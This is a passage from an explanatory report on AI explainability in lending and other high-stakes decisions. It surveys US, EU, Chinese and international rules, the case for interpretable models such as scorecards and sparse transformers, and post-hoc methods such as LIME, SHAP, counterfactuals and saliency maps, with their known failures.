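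A scorecard yields such reasons with simple arithmetic, once the lender has chosen a comparison group. With a neural network, the lender must first work out which features of a long transaction history made the difference. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, addressed this in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It noted in a footnote that post-hoc methods only approximate a model. Lenders who use them must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

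The second circular concerned the checklist of common reasons in the agency's own sample forms. The CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI could not tick a reason from the list unless it accurately and specifically described their own. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of their spending behaviour, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to name the behaviour.

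The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second. The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have the agency's stated view of how that duty applies to complex algorithms, including its warning about post-hoc methods. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in consumer litigation.

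### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors want banks to understand their own models well enough to avoid losses and legal violations. From 2011 the main US text was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on model risk. Under it, supervisors expected documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that letter on 17 April 2026, and two other federal supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same text. Its passage on documentation is much weaker than the letter's. It says that adequate documentation "helps to support" effective risk management, but does not require that an outsider be able to understand the model from the documentation.

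Explanation comes up once in the Federal Reserve's guidance, in the advice on validation. Validators assess whether a model's design is sound, and for some models they may do so by evaluating the theoretical construction. For others, the Federal Reserve says, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. The guidance doesn't define these measures or require validators to test them for faithfulness. A bank could choose the comparison and never examine how its network works.

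The guidance is also unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In the same bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC rescinded several older texts, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the supervisors consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Of the three lenders' systems in the first section, it would cover the statistical scorecard and the neural network that estimates default risk, but not the agent, which is the hardest to explain. The supervisors expect banks to set controls for generative and agentic tools through their own risk management, and they announced that they would request information on banks' use of AI.

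Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes an OCC report from that spring that named "lack of explainability" among the problems of advanced AI and noted that banks might extend generative and agentic systems to material financial decisions. *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the agency, has since called for a different approach to the explainability of language models that concentrates on decisions.

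The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for its examiners. (Federal agencies have called AI "super intelligence" since an executive order in October.) The framework, OCC (2026), applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its central idea is that controls should grow stricter with the consequences of a failure, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is.

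Examiners may use explainability as one factor when placing a system in one of four risk tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the test is whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as "adverse action notices", the refusal letters required by Regulation B. In the OCC's examples, real-time credit decisions fall in the critical tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the tier below.

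This test gets its force from lending law, which requires a refusal notice to contain the actual reasons, so a well-written rationale with no proven connection to the output should not pass. But the framework creates no new duties. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. Poor explainability can lead to closer scrutiny of a system, but the framework does not forbid a bank to use it.

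### Voluntary and international texts

In February 2026, a partnership led by the US Treasury, with executives from more than 100 financial institutions, released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which gives banks something closer to a checklist. According to the law firm Taft's article on Mondaq, it keeps NIST's four functions and divides them into 230 voluntary controls, with examples of evidence that would show a bank had adopted each one.

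The controls follow NIST's numbering. The privacy controls are numbered under Measure 2.10, like NIST's own privacy task, so any controls on explanation should be under Measure 2.9. Taft highlights ten controls for lawyers, on subjects such as legal compliance, suppliers and data consent, and none of them concerns explanation. A bank that followed only these ten could have a thorough compliance programme and still be unable to say why its model refused someone. Even following the full set would mainly show that the bank has a procedure for explaining its models, and the bank would need its own tests to show that a particular explanation is true.

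The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in 2019, and its members revised them in May 2024. Under the 2019 principle on transparency and explainability, people should be able to understand an AI system's outcome, and those adversely affected should be able to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Under the 2024 version, organisations should provide plain information on the data, factors, processes "and/or" logic "where feasible and useful".

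The revision broadened the principle to cover generated content and sources of data, but gave organisations two new grounds for disclosing less. The developer of a language model can argue that explaining the model's logic is not feasible and describe its training data instead. "And/or" had the same effect in the final version of NIST's four principles. The 2024 text keeps the right to challenge an output but drops the 2019 requirement that information about the factors and logic should support the challenge.

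In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability. It describes what different groups, such as users, developers and policymakers, may want from explanations, and methods that could meet those needs at each stage of a system's life. A company can use it to choose a method, but it does not set a threshold for a good enough explanation.

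An older ISO and IEC standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors that influenced a result in a way people can understand. According to a note in the standard, explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?", which NIST assigns to interpretability. A supplier who certifies that its product is explainable in ISO's sense therefore promises that the important factors behind an output can be expressed, which is less than the representation of the mechanism that NIST's definition of explainability calls for.

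The strictest wording is in a non-binding Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in September 2024. Under the framework, developers should keep improving explainability and give clear accounts of a system's internal structure, reasoning logic and outputs that accurately reflect how the system produces its results. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, still treats poor explainability as a risk inherent in the technology. The framework presents explainability as a direction for improvement, with no deadline or measure of success, presumably because nobody could meet this standard for a large neural network.

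Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, people can require an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their rights and interests. The article does not specify what the explanation must contain. People can also refuse such a decision if it was made solely by automated means.

### What a large language model could satisfy today

A language model can already meet most of the requirements on information for operators. Its provider can document the training data, test accuracy and known limits, and the bank can keep the instructions, the documents the model read and everything it wrote. A language model can also meet the OECD principle because of the principle's two qualifications. Guidance for agents is starting to require more than records. For example, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list legibility as a principle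 separate from auditability.

The GDPR and Regulation B are much harder to satisfy when the language model itself makes the decision. The bank can list the data it supplied and test how changes to the application affect the decision, repeating each test many times because the answer may vary. If removing a gap in employment turned most refusals into approvals, the bank would have good evidence that the gap mattered.

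Such a test might satisfy a European court that accepts the CJEU's suggestion. It is a weaker basis for a US notice, which may not omit any principal reason, so the bank would have to test every factor that could have influenced the model, including any that nobody thought to list. The model's own written reasons are not enough to identify the missing factors. In the experiment on religion and loan decisions, they rarely cited religion even where it had changed the outcome. A lender that copied those reasons into its letters would have sent many applicants an incomplete notice and concealed a form of discrimination that the same Act prohibits.

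Banks can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model only to extract the applicant's income, debts and missed payments from bank statements. A scorecard would then turn those figures into a decision. The reasons for a refusal would come from the scorecard, and the applicant could check the figures against the statements. The arrangement fails if the model also supplies a judgement, such as a mark out of ten for "stability of employment". The scorecard would still be readable, but the bank may be unable to explain the mark.

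The table sorts the instruments by their main requirement. The last column covers cases where the language model itself makes or recommends the decision.

| What it asks for | Instrument | Who owes it, and to whom | Must it be faithful? | Could a language model meet it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person affected | Yes: procedure and principles "actually applied" | Partly, by testing changes to the data |
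| | AI Act, Article 86 (probably from December 2027) | Deployer to the person affected | Implied by "meaningful" | Probably, if a person decides and gives their own reasons; otherwise doubtful |
| | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender to the applicant | Yes: accurate, with no principal reason left out | Not reliably |
| | China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Data handler to the person affected | Not stated | Unclear, as the content is unspecified |
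| | OECD principle (voluntary) | AI developers and users to those affected | Not stated | Yes, given "where feasible and useful" |
| Information for operators | AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 for credit) | Provider to deployer | The instructions must be correct | Largely |
| | US model-risk guidance, April 2026 (unenforceable) | The bank, for its own risk management | Not stated | Outside its scope |
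| | OCC examiner framework, November 2026 (no new duties) | The bank, when examiners ask | Implied by the link to refusal notices | Records yes, actual reasons not reliably |
| | Financial Services AI RMF (voluntary) | The institution, for its own governance | Depends on the bank's own tests | Documentation yes |
| | ISO/IEC TS 6254 (voluntary) | No one; it is guidance on methods | No threshold | No pass or fail |
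| Knowledge of the mechanism | TC260 framework (voluntary) | Developers, with no named recipient | Yes: accurately reflects how results arise | No |

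## The case for models that people can read directly

A lender that uses a scorecard can copy its reasons for a refusal straight from the card. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should generally make consequential decisions with models that people can read directly like this, instead of attaching separate explanations to opaque models.

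### Why a separate explanation is sometimes wrong

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a neural network and explains the scores with a second, simpler model. If the simple model matched the network's score for every possible applicant, the bank could use it alone and scrap the network. If the two differ for some applicants, the explanation is wrong for those applicants. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model it explains 90% of the time. One applicant in ten then gets a wrong explanation, and because nobody knows which one, all ten have reason to doubt theirs.

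An explanation can predict the model's answers well and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested after release. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can reproduce many of the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

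This argument works best against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A bank can test a narrower statement, such as "you would have passed with two fewer missed payments". Rudin answers that people often have to combine a score with facts that were not in the model. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to allow for it. A readable score would let the judge see that the seriousness of the charge was left out and how much the other factors counted, which a narrow statement like the bank's would not show.

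She also points out that long questionnaires are more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. With only five entries, about 5% would.

### A scorecard, a rule list and a sum of curves

One of Rudin's examples is a five-line scorecard for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record, one for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point from anyone aged 40 or over. The risks printed on the card follow a simple formula:

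risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − score))

A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, which gives a risk of 50%. A 45-year-old with a long record, but no ordinance arrests, gets two points for the record and loses one for age, so the risk is also 50%. A judge who doubts that these two people are equally likely to be arrested can see which lines of the card to question.

The card looks handmade, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM chose its lines and points from data. It considers whole-number points between −10 and 10 for each possible factor and looks for the card that minimises

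average prediction error + λ × number of lines

where λ is the price of adding a line. The restriction to whole numbers makes the search hard. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical formula is easier but tends to give less accurate cards. Rudin reports that newer methods can find the best card, or nearly the best, within a few minutes when the number of factors is moderate.

A rule list replaces the sum with a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits decides the case. The CORELS algorithm chose these rules from records in Broward County, Florida:

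1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS also penalizes longer rule lists. If λ is 0.01, it keeps a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. A readable model can still be unfair, but anyone can see what to object to. This one predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

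Generalised additive models are more flexible. Each input contributes through its own curve, which the training procedure fits to the data, and the model adds up the contributions:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In an invented credit model, the starting value *b* is −2.0. On the model's curves, two missed payments add 0.9, debts worth 45% of income add 0.4, and eight years with one employer subtract 0.3. The total is −1.0, which the usual conversion turns into a 27% risk of default. The model can treat a third missed payment as much worse than a second without anyone having to choose the categories, as they would for a scorecard.

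Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can inspect as contour maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that these maps are often so irregular that a practitioner cannot interpret them or check them against what is known about the subject. Koike restricted every map to a simple shape. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs. A model's type therefore doesn't guarantee that people can read it, and an additive model with hundreds of jagged maps may be little easier to follow than a neural network.

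### What readability costs in accuracy

Many people assume that readable models must be less accurate. Rudin's example is a chart from a 2016 US defence research programme. The chart plots accuracy against explainability, but it has no units on either axis and is not based on data.

Rudin's evidence against the assumption begins with recidivism. On the Broward County data, the three CORELS rules and COMPAS, a secret questionnaire, had similar rates of both kinds of error, although CORELS used only age, prior offences and sex. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. More relevant is her report that standard machine learning methods and readable ones are about equally accurate at predicting recidivism, across many definitions of it and many types of crime.

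The main example in credit is a 2018 competition run by FICO, a credit-scoring company. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model she helped build won one of the prizes.

Rudin limits her claim to data whose columns already mean something, such as income or number of missed payments. The network at Nubank worked from transaction histories instead, which may be why it still brought a gain. These histories contain patterns that an ordinary credit table leaves out. If analysts discovered such a pattern, they could add it to the table as a new column for a readable model to use.

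Recent comparisons on tabular data are much broader. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better on the most common measures. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a benchmark of 20 datasets in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five kinds of black-box model.

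According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), however, neural networks generally lose on this kind of data to boosted trees, which add up the answers of many small decision trees. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores for both, and for two readable models (logistic regression and a decision tree), on seven datasets, using a measure on which 1 is perfect. XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, was the best black box on six of them. The better readable model came within 0.045 of the best black box on five datasets, and the closest scores were 0.701 and 0.716. On the other two, it trailed by 0.098 and 0.190 (0.448 against 0.638). These results may make readable models look better than they are, because *XNNTab* counts every decision tree as fully interpretable, while Rudin notes that common methods can produce trees with 200 conditions where five would do.

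The accuracy lost by using a readable model therefore ranges from almost none to a great deal, and an organisation has to build both kinds of model to find out how much. Rudin proposes two rules that would make it do so. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule seems hard to argue with, since it would place little burden on a bank and would show a regulator how much accuracy the black box added.

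Readability can also improve accuracy over the course of a project. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records arose. The most accurate models they found used a small number of meaningful terms.

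Rudin explains why simple models so often do well by pointing to the limits of the data. A finite dataset cannot single out one best model, so many different models will have almost the same accuracy. She calls this collection the Rashomon set and argues that if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This is a conjecture about real datasets. Two models in the set may be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. A scorecard shows a refused loan applicant the true reason for the refusal, but another equally accurate scorecard might have approved the loan.

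### Images

A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so a short formula over pixels would explain nothing. Rudin therefore defines readability differently for images, based on how experts justify a classification to each other by pointing at parts of the picture.

She describes a network that learns typical parts of each kind of bird from training pictures. Given a new picture, the network measures how closely parts of the picture resemble those examples, then uses a weighted sum of the similarities to choose the species. To classify a clay-coloured sparrow, it compared the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. A person can check the sum and look at the matching parts, but the similarities still come from ordinary network layers that nobody can read.

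### Language models built to be read

Models that people can read directly are even harder to build for language, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys a growing number of attempts. Two of them make opposite trade-offs between depth and size.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights, the parameters that connect parts of the network, to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a researcher to trace.

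The team then set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the string. Removing the circuits' few components badly damaged performance, which is good evidence that the models used them.

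One circuit also let the researchers predict an error nobody had seen, which is a much harder test of an explanation than whether it sounds right. The circuit measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

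*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) followed up by examining single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the surviving ones could be explained one at a time. This was not true of an ordinary network tested for comparison.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their readable models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of comparable ability. They struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day's work. They consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. They hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and use the results as a guide to what happens inside ordinary networks.

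The company Guide Labs accepted a shallower kind of readability in exchange for size. Its Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe, has about 8 billion parameters. Just before the model chooses a word, it converts its internal state into a sum of concepts. The score of each candidate word then splits exactly into three parts:

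word score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

The last step is therefore like a scorecard for the next word, with at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled lines. The labels come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts that another AI system named.

The company reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. In smaller experiments, the performance penalty from the concept layer did not appear to grow with model size. Steerling-8B is still far behind the leading models. After its second stage of training, it solved 44% of a standard set of school-level arithmetic problems.

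The concepts accounted for 88% of the word scores by the company's measure, but this includes unlabelled concepts, which have no name to read. Labels can also mislead by being incomplete, even when the sum is correct. Madsen and colleagues warn that a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. In a lending model, such a label could make discrimination look like an acceptable reason. The sum also does not explain how the network decided which concepts were present in the text, and the company does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

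### Decisions that need no language model

The main objection to Rudin's position is that no readable model can do what a large language model does. A scorecard cannot answer a customer's questions or make sense of an unfamiliar contract, and the readable language models built so far are either tiny or readable only at the last step.

Her supporters can reply that many regulated decisions require none of these abilities. To estimate the risk of default, a bank needs a few dozen facts about the applicant and a readable model that weighs them. A language model can extract those facts from documents if necessary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, and that people then applied its habits to decisions where even a single error may be unacceptable.

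Commercial interests can discourage the use of readable models even where they would work well enough. A company that charges for each prediction loses its business if customers can calculate the predictions themselves. Readable models also take more expert time to build. Lenders may fear that applicants will game a published scorecard. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when creditworthiness does. That standard is hard to meet, because an applicant can gain points by closing an unused account without becoming any more likely to repay.

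The reply is weaker where the decision depends on judging free text, such as whether a business plan is credible or a medical history suggests a rare disease. Rudin writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box, but her examples mostly involve tabular data, and she wrote before language models could do this kind of work. Her stricter rule would still allow language models here, because it applies only where a readable model performs equally well. The people affected would then need an explanation from some other source.

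## The case for explanations computed after the decision

A bank that keeps using a model people cannot interpret needs post-hoc explanations for its decisions. Supporters of post-hoc explanations argue that people need reasons they can act on, and that a full account of the model would not give them such reasons.

### Reasons people can use

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) start from the aims of a refused applicant, who may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic, which a layperson would struggle to follow anyway.

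Many post-hoc methods also work on any model, because they need only its inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that an organisation can then use the same method to compare explanations of competing models and to explain models that don't exist yet. They concede that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They ask instead for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, defend this compromise on mathematical grounds.

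### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' own method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one near a single case. For a model that reads business plans and estimates the chance of repayment, LIME would explain one estimate as follows:

1. It treats each word in the plan as something that can be present or absent.
2. It makes several thousand copies of the plan, each with a random selection of words removed.
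3. It runs the model on every copy and records the estimates.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. It picks a small number of words, say six, and finds the points for each word that best reproduce the model's estimates.

The last step minimises a weighted error:

error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *z* is an altered copy, *f*(*z*) is the model's estimate for it, *g*(*z*) is the sum of the points for the words still present, and π(*z*) is the copy's weight. If "lawsuit" receives −0.09 points, removing it would raise the estimate by roughly 0.09, at least for plans much like this one.

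Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a fault in a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program classified 94% of new posts correctly, so its accuracy score did not reveal the fault. LIME showed that for one post it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a pattern specific to that collection, which would not help it classify posts from elsewhere.

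LIME's inventors acknowledge its limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of image patches can express that reason. And if the model's output changes in a complicated way even for inputs close to the case being explained, a simple sum won't fit it. LIME can at least measure how well the sum reproduces the model's answers on the altered copies, so a bank can discard explanations that fit badly.

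### Shapley values

A feature attribution explains an output by giving each input a number for its share in that output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known method. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between one person's score and an average score among the inputs.

For example, a hypothetical credit model scores applicants from 0 to 1 using their income and the length of their credit history. The average score is 0.60, but an applicant with a low income and a short history scores 0.20. SHAP assigns part of the −0.40 difference to each input.

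SHAP first needs the score when only one input is known. For income, it keeps this applicant's low income, fills in the credit histories of other applicants in turn, and averages the results. In this example that gives 0.50. The same procedure for the short history gives 0.40. The effect of each input depends on which comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders:

| Order | Effect of low income | Effect of short history |
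|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 to 0.50: −0.10 | 0.50 to 0.20: −0.30 |
| History first | 0.40 to 0.20: −0.20 | 0.60 to 0.40: −0.20 |
| Average (the SHAP share) | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The shares add up to −0.40, and the short credit history is the main reason for the low score.

With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. For *M* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

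where *S* runs through every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the average score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The number of sets doubles with each extra input. Twenty inputs already give more than a million combinations, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimation methods fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to yield Shapley values.

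Lundberg and Lee prove that only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the full difference, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes but the input still contributes at least as much in every combination. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to an improvised split. But the proof takes the average scores as given, and these depend on which people the bank compares the applicant with.

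Suppose the bank compares the same applicant only with people it approved. The average is now 0.80. It falls to 0.45 when low income is known, to 0.60 when short history is known, and still to 0.20 when both are known. The share for income is the average of −0.35 and −0.40, or −0.375, and the share for history is the average of −0.25 and −0.20, or −0.225. Low income is now the main reason, although the applicant, the model and the refusal are the same.

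Both calculations are correct. The first explains why this person scored below the average applicant, and the second why they scored below the average approved applicant. A bank that reports "short credit history" without naming the comparison has given an incomplete answer. If it chooses the comparison after seeing the results, it can also choose which reason to report.

The bank must also decide how to fill in the unknown inputs. The example combined a low income with every credit history in the group, including histories that people on low incomes rarely have. Lundberg and Lee's definition would use only histories that go with such an income, but they also offer the example's simpler method as an approximation. Their definition can also mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research showing that it can give a large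 share to an input that is completely irrelevant to the model.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues propose telling people what would have changed the outcome. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it refused the loan but would have offered it if their income had been £45,000. Such a counterfactual explanation gives the inputs that would have to differ and their new values, and assumes that everything else stays the same.

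Ideally the change is as small as possible. If *x* is the application, *f* the model and *c* the pass mark, the bank looks for an altered application *x*′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ c

A program can search for a counterfactual by running the model on many altered applications and keeping the nearest one that passes. Someone must first decide what "nearest" means, because £5,000 of income and two years of credit history have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues leave that choice open. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help people more than the single closest one, and that the selection should depend partly on what a person can change.

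A counterfactual needs no comparison group, and the EU's highest court has suggested that offering one might satisfy data protection law. Wachter and colleagues wanted lenders to go beyond the law by offering counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those a person makes with a computer's help.

Assuming that everything else stays the same can cause problems. An applicant who raises their income by changing jobs also resets their years with one employer, which the model may penalise. Wachter and colleagues recommend calculating such linked changes together.

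A true counterfactual also does not show that the model's reason is a good one. Wachter and colleagues mention a person who trusts others for being Capricorns. If a credit model did the same, the lender could truthfully tell an applicant that they would have got the loan if they were a Capricorn. The applicant could not change their birthday, but would have strong grounds for contesting the decision.

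### Saliency maps and random networks

The best-known tests of post-hoc methods date from 2018 to 2022, so the models in them are small by today's standards. The earliest were tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. Researchers often judged these maps by eye.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output and continuing until no learned parameters remained. After each step, they recomputed the saliency maps and measured their similarity to the originals. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal when the learned parameters are replaced.

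The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, and from the related Guided GradCAM did not change. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. The maps from GradCAM did change, as did plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

Integrated Gradients adds up these responses along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the team randomised several blocks of layers, its map for a picture of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline, but the pattern of positive and negative values had lost almost all resemblance to the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the map as a good explanation of a network that no longer worked.

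In a second experiment, the team shuffled the labels of the training images so that the networks could only memorise them. The networks matched the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

A method that gives the same map for a trained and a random network can't help a developer find faults in the trained one. But whether a method passes the randomisation test, which checks for this, can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with purpose-built images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. It reports that Guided Backpropagation passed this version, as plain gradients did.

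Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image network and found that randomising the parameters greatly changed the maps. This result shows that the maps depend on what the network learned, though they could still describe it badly.

### Methods that disagree

If two methods explain the same decision differently, a bank has to know which to believe. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

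The team then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. On a neural network trained on COMPAS records, with seven inputs for each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which had 20 inputs, and worst on text. For a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on the word, its rank and the direction of its effect for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

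The strongest and weakest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP ranked large patches of a picture in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Two gradient-based methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Part of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. Both measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Integrated Gradients agreed with another method that also estimates how much each input contributed, but both disagreed with the sensitivity measures. An input can contribute a lot to a score even if changing it slightly would make no difference, so both kinds of result can be correct. Similarly, the two SHAP results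 for the invented applicant disagree, though neither contains a mistake.

This helps little if users don't know which question each method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how new it was. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which favors plausible explanations over faithful ones.

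Of the 14 survey participants who had met the problem in their everyday work, seven relied on personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve it, and only two suggested measuring how well the explanation fitted the model. A small survey from 2022 can't establish what banks do now, but these answers show why a bank should have a written procedure for resolving the problem.

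*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it. That could spare a bank some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. People can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading, so an auditor should not rely on explanations that only the model's owner has produced.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

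Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a person who sees only the attribution can work out how the model behaves near their own case. An applicant might want to know, for example, whether a slightly higher income would help. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the shares given to the inputs add up to the difference between the person's score and the comparison average. Linear means that if the model adds up a separate curve for each input, each input gets the share it would have had on its own.

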